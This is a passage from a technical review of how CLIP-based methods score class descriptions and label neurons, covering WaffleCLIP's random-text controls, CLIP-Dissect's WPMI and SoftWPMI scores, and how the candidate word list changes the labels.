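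Other examples show why the scores are hard to read as explanations. "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched stock photos of jaguars, apparently because of the syllable "stock". GPT-3 described "Vespa", which is a scooter in ImageNet, as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. Every sentence also contains the class name, so a high score for "tiger, which has stripes" may come entirely from "tiger".

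The accuracy gain from descriptions is also smaller when the baseline is stronger. Menon and Vondrick compared their method with bare class names and found a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a {class}." as the baseline for the same version of CLIP, and adding descriptions raised accuracy from 62.01% to 63.12%, a gain of 1.1 points.

### Random words in place of descriptions

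Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random text to test whether their content produced the remaining gain. Their method, WaffleCLIP, completes the sentence "A photo of a {class}, which has …" with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". Each class gets 30 such sentences, and the method averages their scores as before. On eight datasets with ViT-B/32, random text averaged 58.57% and GPT-3's descriptions 58.56%. Random text scored slightly lower than the descriptions with two other versions of CLIP, at 68.95% against 69.14% and 54.20% against 54.77%.

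Roth and colleagues also ran several intermediate experiments, which help to explain this result:

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy on eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 |
| random words and characters | 58.57 |
| a random selection of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| a different random selection for each class | 56.82 |
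| GPT-3's descriptions of the class, with their words shuffled | 57.55 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of some other class | 55.03 |

Giving every class the same descriptions preserves two thirds of the gain, even though shared descriptions contain nothing that distinguishes one class from another. The model of averaged templates in the previous section would explain this, since it applies to any text that all classes share, whether or not the text makes sense. In another of the experiments, adding random noise directly to the embeddings didn't help, so the variation apparently has to pass through the text encoder.

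WaffleCLIP therefore shows that a gain of this size does not require meaningful descriptions. It does not rule out that the meaning of GPT-3's descriptions helps, and the table contains some evidence that it does. When each class has different surrounding text, that text gives some classes an advantage on every image, so a different random selection of descriptions for each class does worse than no description. GPT-3's descriptions also differ from class to class and are equally numerous, but they score 1.7 points higher than the random selection. The two conditions differ only in whether the descriptions fit the class, so the fit must account for the difference. The fit may do little more than offset the disadvantage of using different text for each class.

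Whether the descriptions match the class matters on some datasets but not on others. Giving each class another class's descriptions lowered accuracy by about five points on scenes and on textures. On birds it made almost no difference (52.47% with the right descriptions and 52.52% with the wrong ones). Either the descriptions of different species are too similar, or CLIP cannot detect the features they mention.

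Descriptions and random text also change different predictions. GPT-3's descriptions changed many more of CLIP's answers than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. Adding the descriptions to random text and category words raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%, but did not help on three further datasets.

Roth and colleagues also argue that if the content of the descriptions were useful, scoring each class by its best-matching description should work well. Over 11 datasets, this gave 54.74%, less than averaging (56.05%) and slightly less than using no descriptions (55.01%). This argument is weaker than the others because taking the highest of several noisy scores also helps the wrong classes. Volkov and colleagues found that taking the highest score also did worse than averaging when they used ordinary templates.

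### Tests that remove the class name

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to WaffleCLIP in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* They used the class name in only one sentence and left it out of the descriptions. Apple pie, for example, had "An image of apple pie." and "crispy brown crust". This kept the descriptions from helping merely by repeating the name in different wording.

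They also selected descriptions instead of using everything a language model wrote. For each image, CLIP first picks a few likely classes by name. For each of these classes, the method then chooses five descriptions that match images of that class better than images of the other likely classes. This requires some labelled training images of every class. The last two columns of the table below use this selection, first on a pool of texts that Ma and colleagues label "random" and then on the descriptions from Menon and Vondrick.

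| Dataset | Name only (%) | Name and GPT-3's descriptions (%) | Name and texts selected from random pool (%) | Name and selected descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 62.18 | 62.57 |
| Birds | 51.69 | 51.79 | 52.31 | 53.80 |
| Satellite images | 40.92 | 43.31 | 40.82 | 49.89 |
| Scenes | 39.01 | 39.91 | 40.44 | 42.64 |
| Textures | 43.09 | 43.09 | 44.73 | 47.23 |
| Flowers | 62.81 | 62.97 | 66.12 | 66.37 |

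Without the repeated name, GPT-3's full set of descriptions adds almost nothing on four of the six datasets. Selected descriptions add more. On satellite images they beat the random pool by nine points, a gap that is hard to explain except by their content. On flowers, the random pool is almost as good. If the random texts are meaningless, as the label suggests, most of the gain on flowers comes from fitting texts to the training images. Ma and colleagues also report each result at the class-name weight that gave the highest accuracy, so all the gains are somewhat inflated.

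A further test left the class name out of the final choice. On ImageNet, accuracy was then 11.65% with a language model's descriptions, 0.08% with randomly assigned ones, and 50.16% with selected ones. The randomly assigned descriptions did about as well as guessing among all 1,000 classes. The language model's descriptions did over a hundred times better, so CLIP does get some information from them, but far less than from the names. On birds, they gave only 3.47%. The 50.16% is not directly comparable, because the selected descriptions only had to decide among three classes that CLIP had already picked by name. Guessing among those three would give at most 33%, so the selected descriptions do contribute something.

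*MADS* (2025) also removed the names. Accuracy dropped by 53 to 63% with Menon and Vondrick's method and by 41 to 43% with CuPL, which has a language model write whole sentences about each class.

To find the text that image-text models match best with a class, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained a language model with a reward for descriptions whose embeddings lay close to those of the class's images. They tested seven image-text models on six datasets, and the resulting descriptions gave higher accuracy than the standard 80 templates in 33 of the 42 combinations. In 10 of those 33, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions contained any information about the class. A typical uninformative description was "Click to enlarge photo of", followed by the class name.

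For one model, EVA, accuracy on pets rose from 91.80% to 94.52% with descriptions, none of which were informative. About 45% of CLIP's descriptions of flowers contained no information, and most of the others gave facts that are not visible in a picture, such as where a plant grows. This fits CLIP's training on web captions, which often mention such facts. On birds, however, 83.5% of CLIP's descriptions were informative, so the preference for uninformative descriptions is not universal.

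More recent comparisons do not settle how much the content contributes. Liang and Davis asked a language model how each class differs from its neighbours in a hierarchy, for example a cleaver from a letter opener. Over five datasets, these descriptions averaged 78.49%, versus 76.64% for Menon and Vondrick's method and 76.19% for hand-written templates. Liang and Davis did not include a random-text control, so the content may not explain the whole lead. On ImageNet, the lead over the templates was half a point when ChatGPT wrote the descriptions and disappeared when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) tested several sets of category descriptions on scanned archive pages and found no clear relation between the set used and CLIP's accuracy. Researchers still use both Menon and Vondrick's method and WaffleCLIP as baselines, as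 in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026).

### From classes to neuron labels

WaffleCLIP users see only the class name, so it does not matter that "foot loud" helped to produce it. In neuron labeling, the highest-scoring text is itself the result, and people will read it as a statement about what the neuron does. It does little harm if "ATM" scores higher than "cash machine" because it is more common in captions, but a label is misleading if it scores highest because it resembles the wording around stock photos.

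Averaging over templates gives less protection in labelling than in classification, because a labelling method then picks the single highest-scoring text from the whole candidate list. The longer the list, the more likely some text is to score highly by accident. A researcher can estimate the size of this effect by scoring an equally long list of random strings the same way. If the best real label scores 0.31 and the best random string scores 0.30, the label's score is weak evidence that its meaning fits the neuron.

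## How does the candidate vocabulary enter a neuron's score?

A method that picks labels from a candidate vocabulary can only return words on that list. In CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, each word's score also depends on the other words on the list, so adding a word can change a neuron's label even when the new word describes that neuron badly.

### The three steps of CLIP-Dissect

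CLIP-Dissect needs a network, a set of probe images and a list of words. It then works as follows:

1. CLIP embeds every image and every word. The cosine similarity between image x and word t becomes the entry P(x, t) in a large table, which has a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. The network processes the same images, and the method records each neuron's activation on each image. In a convolutional network, a neuron has an activation at every position in the image, so the method averages over positions.
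3. A similarity function compares the neuron's activations with each column of the table. The word whose column gets the highest score becomes the label.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to compare the layers of several image networks, with 113,305 probe images and 20,000 common English words, so the table would have about 2.3 billion entries. The table depends only on CLIP, the images and the words, so the same one works for every neuron in every network. Oikarinen and Weng's published code gives CLIP each word without a template.

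The word list limits the possible answers. An output neuron for the ImageNet class "sea lion" cannot get the right name from a list of single words. Oikarinen and Weng therefore measured the share of exactly correct labels only with lists that contained the correct names. They also tried joining pairs of words, using the 100 best single words for each neuron.

The probe images do not limit the answers in the same way. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output neurons of an ImageNet network using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds. The method still gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species to 22 of 59 bird neurons. This is possible because a dog neuron responds more to some CIFAR-100 pictures than to others, and CLIP's similarity scores between those pictures and the breed's name may follow a similar pattern.

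The method may not choose a suitable word even when it is on the list. Oikarinen and Weng report that their method labelled a neuron in an early layer "zebra", although the neuron probably detects stripes. The word "stripes" was on the list, and the method gave it to other neurons. These choices depend on the similarity function.

### The WPMI score

The simplest approach is to choose the word with the highest average similarity to the neuron's top images. One problem is that some words fit almost any picture. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, found a severe form of this problem in a captioning model. They took the five most common captions in its training data, such as one about a man with a tennis racquet on a court, and paired them with pictures they did not fit. For 73% of the images, the model gave one of these wrong captions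 a higher probability than a correct human-written caption.

Their remedy was to rank captions by mutual information, which lowers the score of a caption that would be likely for any picture. Hernandez and colleagues did something similar in MILAN, the neuron-captioning model described in the first section. As they explain in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, they score a description d of a neuron's top images E by

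log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The score is called weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), and its weight λ, set to 0.2, determines how much it penalises common descriptions. MILAN uses trained models to estimate both probabilities. Oikarinen and Weng calculate them from the table P, which requires no training but makes both depend on the word list.

The calculation starts with a single image. A softmax turns the image's similarities into probabilities that add up to 1 over the whole list:

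p(t | x) = exp(a P(x, t)) / Z(x),  where Z(x) = the sum of exp(a P(x, s)) over every word s on the list

The constant a controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best-matching words. Next, the method takes the set B(k) of images that most activate neuron k and multiplies the word's probabilities for those images. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p(t | B(k)) = the sum of log p(t | x) over the images x in B(k)

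Finally, the method estimates how common the word is by averaging p(t | B(j)) over all the neurons j that it is labelling together, usually those of one layer. This average is p(t), and the score is

wpmi(t, k) = log p(t | B(k)) − λ log p(t)

Oikarinen and Weng use a = 2, λ = 0.6 and the top 28 images for each neuron.

Because of the second term, a label partly describes how a neuron differs from the others in its layer. A word that fits the top images of many neurons in the layer gets a lower score for all of them. Running the method on a single neuron with λ = 1 gives every word a score of zero, because the average then covers only that neuron and the two terms are equal.

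This may help explain the "zebra" label. If many neurons in an early layer respond to stripes, "stripes" will look common there, and a more specific word may score higher. Oikarinen and Weng themselves attribute the label to the method's difficulty in separating a concept from objects that often appear with it.

### How the other words affect the score

The other words on the list enter the score only through Z(x), the denominator of the softmax. In the first term of WPMI, this denominator has no effect on the ranking of words. Written out, the term is

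log p(t | B(k)) = a × (the sum of P(x, t) over B(k)) − (the sum of log Z(x) over B(k))

The second sum is the same for every word, so it cancels in a comparison of two words and leaves *a* times each word's total similarity to the top images. If λ were 0, WPMI would therefore rank words by their similarity to the average of the top images' embeddings, each scaled to length 1.

The denominator does not cancel in p(t), because p(t) is an average over neurons with different top images. Let Z(j) be the product of the denominators for neuron j's images. Adding a word to the list increases every Z(j), most of all for neurons whose top images fit the new word. Those neurons then contribute less to p(t) for all the old words. If an old word got much of its p(t) from those neurons, its p(t) falls more than that of other old words, and its score rises relative to theirs. If the new word fitted all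 the images equally well, every Z(j) would grow by the same factor and the old words would keep their ranking.

A small example shows how this can change a label. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with one top image, and λ = 1. The image for neuron 1 shows a dog on a lawn, the image for neuron 2 shows a cat, and the image for neuron 3 shows a field. The exponentiated similarities, exp(a P(x, t)), are as follows:

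| Word | Neuron 1 (dog on lawn) | Neuron 2 (cat) | Neuron 3 (field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| grass | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

With λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of p(t | B(k)) / p(t). The ranking stays the same if we drop the logarithm and divide by the total over the three neurons instead of the average. The score for neuron 1 is then its share of the word's total probability. The next table gives these shares for a list containing only "dog" and "grass", and then for a list that also contains "cat".

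| List | Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total | Neuron 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two words | dog | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.250 | 1.550 | 0.323 |
| two words | grass | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 1.450 | 0.345 |
| three words | dog | 0.471 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.853 | 0.552 |
| three words | grass | 0.471 | 0.040 | 0.667 | 1.177 | 0.400 |
| three words | cat | 0.059 | 0.800 | 0.111 | 0.970 | 0.061 |

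With two words on the list, the method labels neuron 1 "grass". Adding "cat" changes the label to "dog", although "cat" scores only 0.061.

"Dog" and "grass" fit the first picture equally well, so their scores differ only in the second term. When "cat" is missing, the softmax divides the cat picture between the two available words and assigns 80% to "dog". This makes "dog" look common, which lowers its score for neuron 1. When "cat" is on the list, the cat picture adds only 0.16 to the total for "dog", so "dog" looks more specific to neuron 1.

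Adding a word to the list does not change the ratio between two existing words' probabilities for any one image. For the cat picture, "dog" is four times as probable as "grass" with either list. The change comes from summing probabilities across images whose denominators have grown by different amounts.

Both labels fit the picture, which contains a dog and grass. But someone who reads "grass" can't tell that the label depended on "cat" being missing from the list. The longer list also changes neuron 2's label from "dog" to "cat", which is an obvious improvement and shows the more familiar effect of a missing word.

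Adding a near-synonym of a word already in the list can also change the label. Suppose that someone adds "puppy" instead of "cat", and that "puppy" has exactly the same similarities as "dog". Neuron 1's share is then 0.341 for both "dog" and "puppy" and 0.319 for "grass", so the label again changes from "grass", even though the list describes nothing new. The synonym raises the denominator by 80% for the cat picture, where "dog" has its highest probability, but by only 25% for the field, where "grass" has its highest.

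These examples use tiny lists to make the effect visible. Adding one word to a list of 20,000 typically raises a denominator by about 0.005%, which compounds to about 0.14% over 28 images. That could change a label only if two words were almost tied. Replacing the list, or adding a large group of related words, can have a much greater effect. Suppose a new list has more words for animals, and the denominators for animal pictures grow by 6% more than those for other pictures. Over 28 images, the difference compounds to a factor of about five (1.06²⁸ ≈ 5.1). Neurons with animal pictures would then have only a fifth of their previous weight, relative to other neurons, in determining which words are common.

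### SoftWPMI

WPMI treats the top 28 images as equally relevant and ignores all the others. But nobody knows how many images really show what a neuron responds to, and the number may differ from neuron to neuron. Oikarinen and Weng therefore developed SoftWPMI, in which each image belongs to the set B(k) with some probability r(x). If the image belongs, it multiplies the word's score by p(t | x), and if it does not, it multiplies it by 1. The expected factor is

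r(x) p(t | x) + (1 − r(x))

Assuming that the images belong to the set independently of one another, the first term of the score becomes

log E[p(t | B(k))] = the sum of log(1 − r(x) + r(x) p(t | x)) over the probe images

The second term is again λ times the logarithm of an average over neurons, now calculated from these expected values. If every r(x) is either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary WPMI.

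Oikarinen and Weng set r(x) to 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most and lower it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images get 0, so they have no effect. They use a = 10 and λ = 1. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the same function to a model for breast X-rays, with its own set of concepts.

The values 0.998 and 0.97 look almost the same, but they give the images very different weights when the list is long. With 20,000 words, a typical p(t | x) is about 1/20,000, or 0.00005. That is far smaller than 1 − r(x), which runs from 0.002 for the first image to 0.03 for the hundredth. When p(t | x) is so small, it adds approximately

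p(t | x) × r(x) / (1 − r(x))

to the score. The multiplier r(x) / (1 − r(x)) is 499 for the first image and about 32 for the hundredth, so the first counts about 15 times as much. SoftWPMI also tolerates a top image that doesn't fit. In WPMI, a probability close to zero for one image can ruin a word's score, whereas in SoftWPMI the factor for an image can never fall below 1 − r(x).

That lower limit also prevents the denominator, Z(x), from cancelling in the first term. In WPMI, Z(x) can be separated out because p(t | x) stands alone inside the logarithm, but in SoftWPMI the logarithm contains 1 − r(x) + r(x) exp(a P(x, t)) / Z(x), which can't be split this way. Changing the other candidates can therefore change how words rank even before the second term is included.

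Suppose a neuron has two top images, both with r(x) = 0.9. The exponentiated similarities for the first and second images are 8 and 1 for "dog", and 3 and 3 for "ball". The first term of WPMI ranks "ball" higher whatever other words are on the list, because 3 × 3 is more than 8 × 1. With only these two words on the list, SoftWPMI also ranks "ball" higher, with scores of 0.268 for "ball" and 0.245 for "dog" before taking logarithms. Adding "tennis", with similarities of 0.5 and 8, puts "dog" first at 0.127, followed by "ball" at 0.109 and "tennis" at 0.097. "Tennis" lowers the probabilities of both old words for the second image, which favours "ball" over "dog". The 0.1 that SoftWPMI adds to every factor is then a larger share of those two words' factors for that image, so the image separates them less than before.

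### Scoring each word on its own

Other similarity functions score each word independently of the other candidates. One picks the word nearest to the average of the top images, and some methods for naming SAE features work similarly. A new candidate can still become the label if it scores highest, but it cannot change the order of the existing candidates.

Oikarinen and Weng tested two functions of this kind, cosine similarity and rank reorder. The first takes the cosine similarity between a neuron's activations and a word's column in the similarity table. The second rearranges the neuron's activations in the order of the word's similarities and measures how far the result differs from the true activations. They tested both on the output neurons of an ImageNet network, with the 1,000 class names as candidates. The table below lists the percentage of exactly correct names with each set of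 probe images, including the three results quoted in the first section.

| Similarity function | Do other words affect the score? | ImageNet validation images (%) | Broden (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | no | 15.9 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Rank reorder | no | 89.8 | 57.5 | 36.3 |
| WPMI | yes | 87.0 | 47.1 | 23.8 |
| SoftWPMI | yes | 95.0 | 70.5 | 46.2 |

With all three sets of images, SoftWPMI is the most accurate and rank reorder beats WPMI. A score can therefore be accurate without comparing words with one another. Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity does badly because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Cosine similarity adequately described only one of the eight hidden neurons they applied it to.

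The ranking changes slightly with the longer list of 20,000 common words. This list often lacks the exact class name, so Oikarinen and Weng used a language model to measure how similar each label was in meaning to the correct name. On ImageNet images, WPMI scored 0.530, SoftWPMI 0.526, rank reorder 0.490 and cosine 0.282. The two WPMI functions are practically equal here, although SoftWPMI was eight points ahead on exact names.

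All these results may somewhat overstate how well WPMI works. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings that gave the best results on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, which are also the neurons in the test. The best settings for hidden neurons may be different.

A later function scores each word separately and comes close to SoftWPMI. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which describes a way to build classifiers whose decisions go through named concepts, calls it "cos cubed". The function takes a neuron's values and a word's values across the probe images, subtracts the average from each set, cubes the results and computes their cosine similarity. Cubing gives more weight to strong activations, since a value twice as large counts eight times as much. Subtracting the average means that a word gets no credit for fitting every image equally well, which is part of what the second term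 of WPMI achieves by comparing neurons. On the same kind of output neurons, cos cubed matched SoftWPMI in the meaning of its labels, was slightly less accurate on exact names and did far better than plain cosine.

A function that is poor at choosing labels may still be useful for checking them. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. Cosine similarity was one of five that passed both basic checks, but WPMI was not. The checks test whether a measure's score falls after large random changes to the record of which images show the concept. That record can come from people or from a dataset's labels, whereas CLIP-Dissect has to use CLIP's raw similarities, so the two results do not contradict each other.

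### Scores and cutoffs

Researchers also use SoftWPMI scores to decide which neurons have a trustworthy label. Oikarinen and Weng rated how well labels matched the top images of randomly chosen neurons on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.655. They then set a cutoff at 0.16, the lowest score above which the average rating reached 0.75. Labels below the cutoff averaged only 0.53, so the score is related to label quality. By this cutoff, 77.8% of the neurons they examined in a ResNet-50 were interpretable.

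The cutoff applies only to lists similar to theirs. Doubling a list of 20,000 words with new words that fit the images about as well as the old ones would halve every softmax probability. By the approximation given earlier for long lists, it would also roughly halve the SoftWPMI scores. A neuron with a score of 0.20 would drop to about 0.10 and count as uninterpretable, even if it kept the same label.

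Dorszewski and colleagues keep the neurons that score above their layer's average, rather than using a fixed cutoff, because the score depends on the words and the probe images. This gave mean thresholds between 0.17 and 0.21 for the five networks they studied. They acknowledge that this method selects a similar number of neurons from every layer and so hides differences in how interpretable the layers are. Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words appeared as labels for the neurons they kept, but the other 18,550 still contributed to the denominator for every image.

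Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the interpretability of SAE features by averaging each feature's highest SoftWPMI score. They compare an ordinary SAE with their modified version. The ordinary SAE scored from 0.154 to 0.220 depending on the CLIP-like model, although its features were the same. The modified version scored higher with all seven models. Comparing two networks can thus be informative if the concept list, images and CLIP model are the same for both, but a single score means little without knowing all three.

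A researcher could add words without changing the existing scores by calculating the denominators once from a fixed reference list and using them for every candidate. A new word would then replace a neuron's current label only if it scored higher.

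## How much do neuron labels change when the candidate list changes?

A neuron can get a poor label because the candidate list lacks the right word or because it includes a wrong word that scores higher. In one experiment, researchers added at most 600 tailor-made candidates to a list of many thousands. Between 17% and 48% of the neurons and features they tested received one of the new labels, which usually fitted better than the old ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how many hidden neurons change label when the same method is used with two ready-made word lists.

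### Five lists for neurons with known names

Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect with five word lists on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet's validation set as the probe images each time. They measured the cosine similarity between each label and the neuron's true class name, first with the sentence encoder mpnet and then with CLIP's own text encoder.

| Candidate list | Similarity to true name (mpnet) | Similarity to true name (CLIP) |
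|---|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 | 0.739 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.416 | 0.746 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.470 | 0.766 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.526 | 0.790 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.975 | 0.990 |

Among the lists of common words, longer ones did better, but the shortest list overall did best by far. Broden's list did as well as the 3,000-word list, though it is less than half as long.

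A candidate list needs to cover what the neurons respond to, and a longer list helps only because it is more likely to do so. How common a word is in English has little to do with the distinctions an image network makes. For example, ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and many breeds have rare names or names of several words. If the list contains only common single words, the best available label for a neuron that responds to one breed may be "terrier" or just "dog".

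Nearly all the advantage of using the class names comes from neurons that received exactly the right name. With that list, 95.0% of the labels were exactly right and so have a similarity of 1. Since the average across all labels is 0.975, the other 5% must average about 0.49. The wrong labels were therefore about as similar to the correct name as a typical label from the 20,000 common words.

A low score in the table can mean that the list had no good word or that the method failed to pick one. To separate the two, a researcher could find the word on each list closest to the true name and check how often the method picked it. Another of Oikarinen and Weng's tests gives some idea of how often the method misses a good word. They took a network trained to recognise scenes and kept the 267 output neurons whose names appear in Broden. With Broden's concepts as candidates and its pictures as probe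 images, CLIP-Dissect gave 58% of these neurons the right name and the other 42% a wrong one, even though the right name was always on the list.

Changing the probe images had a larger effect than cutting the list to 3,000 words. With the 20,000 common words, replacing ImageNet images with CIFAR-100 images lowered the mpnet similarity from 0.526 to 0.366.

These results may not carry over to hidden neurons, which have no class names and so no ideal list. If a hidden neuron responds to curved edges, adding dog breeds to the list adds only wrong labels. One list may also suit some layers better than others. When Oikarinen and Weng rated labels from the 20,000 common words on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for a ResNet-50 was 0.815 in the first layer and 0.550 in a middle layer. They point out that some neurons have no simple description at all, so a better list might not eliminate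 this difference.

Two papers test the effects of list size and content on a related task, using named concepts to explain how a model classifies images. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) drew random subsets from a list of 4,751 concepts and measured how often predictions made through those concepts agreed with CLIP's own. Agreement was 69% with 250 concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 92.6% with 3,000, and the full list added only 0.3 points. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that when lists were short, selected concepts gave better results than the same number of random ones, so size alone does not explain the gains.

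In that task, many concepts together describe an image, so others can partly replace a missing one. A neuron label is usually a single word or phrase, so a concept missing from the candidate list probably does more harm.

### Wrong labels when the right word is available

Some of CLIP-Dissect's best-known errors were not caused by words missing from the candidate list. Oikarinen and Weng describe the neuron it labelled "zebra", which probably detects stripes, and another in the first layer of a network that it labelled "underwater", which probably responds to blue. Human annotators made the same mistake. In an early layer of another network, CLIP-Dissect labelled several neurons "snorkeling", while the captioning model MILAN described them in terms of blue or green objects.

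"Blue" and "stripes" are common English words, so a longer list would not have prevented these errors. A shorter list without "zebra", "underwater" and "snorkeling" might have produced the simpler labels. But the more specific words may be right for neurons in later layers, which respond to objects and scenes more often.

If early layers can be labelled only with colours and textures, and later layers only with objects, the labels can't show which layers respond to what. Dorszewski and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 20,000 words for every layer of several image networks. They found mostly colours in the first layer and mostly objects, animals and plants in the last.

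Dorszewski and colleagues are confident that their main conclusions would hold with a different list, although they report no test of this. Their claim is plausible because they count categories rather than individual words. If a new list changes a neuron's label from "dog" to "puppy", the neuron stays in the category of natural things. But the new list would have to cover the same categories. ImageNet's class names are nearly all objects and living things, so with that list the first layer's labels could not have been mostly colours.

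Their list also contained words that make poor labels for anything. Of the 1,450 words that appeared as labels, 204 belong to the categories "abstract", "names" and "unknown", such as "itinerary", "fujifilm" and "slashdot". Each of these categories accounts for less than 5% of the neurons in any layer. Removing such words would change those neurons' labels but might not improve them, because the list may have no good name for a neuron labelled "slashdot".

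### Adding candidates written for the neurons

Bouanani and colleagues tested what happens when a list grows by candidates that a model has written for the neurons in question. They also propose a new way of scoring candidates, contrastive semantic projection (CSP), which is meant to prevent errors such as "cat" for a neuron that responds to cartons. It works as follows:

1. Take the 30 images that activate the neuron most.
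2. Pair each one, x⁺, with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average, x⁻. For a picture of a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa.
3. Subtract from the first image's embedding the part that points in the same direction as the second's: v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻).
4. Add up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and choose the candidate whose text embedding matches the total best.

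The constant γ sets how much to subtract. With γ = 1, v keeps nothing that points in the direction of the contrasting image.

The base list consisted of the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. To extend it, the researchers showed nine top images for each unit to InternVL3, a model that takes images and text and writes text, and asked for three labels of up to four words. In another version, the model also saw nine contrasting images and was asked to name what only the top images had in common. They did this for 200 neurons in each of two ResNets and 200 features in each of two SAEs, a standard one ("Vanilla") and one that keeps only the 64 most active features ("TopK").

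Five scoring methods then selected labels from each list: CLIP-Dissect, CSP with γ = 1, CSP with γ = 0.5, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations. SemanticLens compares each candidate with the average embedding of the top images, and Linear Explanations fits a linear model to the unit's whole range of activations.

Bouanani and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly in two ways. For diffusion mean activation (DMA), an image generator draws pictures of the label:

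DMA = (average activation on the generated pictures) / (highest activation on any probe image)

If a neuron's average activation on the pictures is 2 and its highest activation on a probe image is 5, DMA is 40%. The simulation correlation score (SCS) uses real images that were not used to choose the label. It is the correlation between the unit's activation on each image and SigLIP's score for how well the label fits that image. Both measures depend on how another model relates the label to images.

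The next table gives DMA for each model, averaged over the five scoring methods. The last column is the average number of units, out of 200, that received an added label when the writer had seen contrasting images.

| Model | Base list (%) | With added labels (%) | With added labels, contrasting images shown (%) | Units with an added label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 74 |
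| ResNet-50 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 | 86 |
| SAE-TopK | 54.3 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 65 |
| SAE-Vanilla | 31.7 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 69 |

Overall, the added labels raised DMA by 8.0% of its original value, or by 10.3% if the writer had seen contrasting images. Depending on the model, scoring method and type of added label, between 34 and 95 of the 200 units received one of the added labels.

CSP and SemanticLens score each candidate separately, so adding candidates can change a unit's label only if a new candidate scores highest. For these methods, the number of units labeled with a new candidate is also the number of labels that changed. For CLIP-Dissect it is a minimum, because the softmax can also reorder the old candidates when new ones are added.

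The number of changed labels is a poor guide to how much the labels improved. With CSP at γ = 1, 95 of the 200 ResNet-50 units received an added label, and the average DMA of all 200 rose from 34.4% to 41.2%. The other 105 kept their old labels, so the 95 gained about 14 points each on average. In SAE-Vanilla, 59 units received an added label but gained only about 2 points each.

The candidates mattered about as much as the scoring method. On the ResNet-50 with the base list, switching from SemanticLens to CSP raised DMA from 28.2% to 34.4%, and adding candidates then gave a similar gain. The correlation measure rose much less, from 24.6% with the base list to 25.9% with the best additions, averaged over all models and scoring methods. The new labels may mostly have better described what activates a unit strongly, which DMA measures, while the correlation also counts all the images that activate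 it weakly.

These gains do not show that longer lists are better in general, because the model generated the added labels from the top images of the same units it was labelling. The added labels were also phrases, such as "natural forest setting", that can describe a whole scene, while class names usually refer to a single object. Adding 600 unrelated phrases as a control would show how much of the gain comes from the fit to the units.

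The share of units that took an added label is comparable to the result from Zaigrajew and colleagues. Their loop, described in the first section, gave a quarter of neurons a newly written label. The starting list still affects what such a loop can find. They report that the search failed to find the right concept for a feature related to graduation attire, and they attribute this partly to the starting names. None of those names were related to the feature, so the language model had nothing useful to build on.

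### Additions that did not help

In SAE-Vanilla, CLIP-Dissect gave 56 of the 200 features a label written with contrasting images, but DMA barely changed, from 33.4% to 33.3%. On the ResNet-101, the DMA of Linear Explanations rose from 34.6% to 38.5% with labels written from top images alone. It rose only to 36.9% with labels written from both top and contrasting images, which were supposed to be better.

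Such averages combine different kinds of label change. For one unit, switching between the two sets of added labels changed CSP's choice from "dogs in park" to "people sitting on benches", and the activation on generated pictures rose from 0.09 to 0.25 of the maximum. For the same unit, the Linear Explanations label changed from "park bench" to "outdoor park setting", and the activation fell from 0.14 to 0.05. For another unit, the Linear Explanations label changed from "standing posture" to "standing behavior", which counts as a change but hardly alters the meaning.

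A label can also change from one wrong answer to another. Bouanani and colleagues describe a neuron in the ResNet-101 whose top images CSP summarized as "green court". CLIP-Dissect labeled it "miniature schnauzer" with one set of added candidates and "koto", a Japanese string instrument, with the other. Pictures of either barely activated the neuron. Neither label reads like a description of a green court, so both probably came from the base list, which would mean that the added candidates changed the label even though the new label wasn't one of them.

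### Lists for medical images

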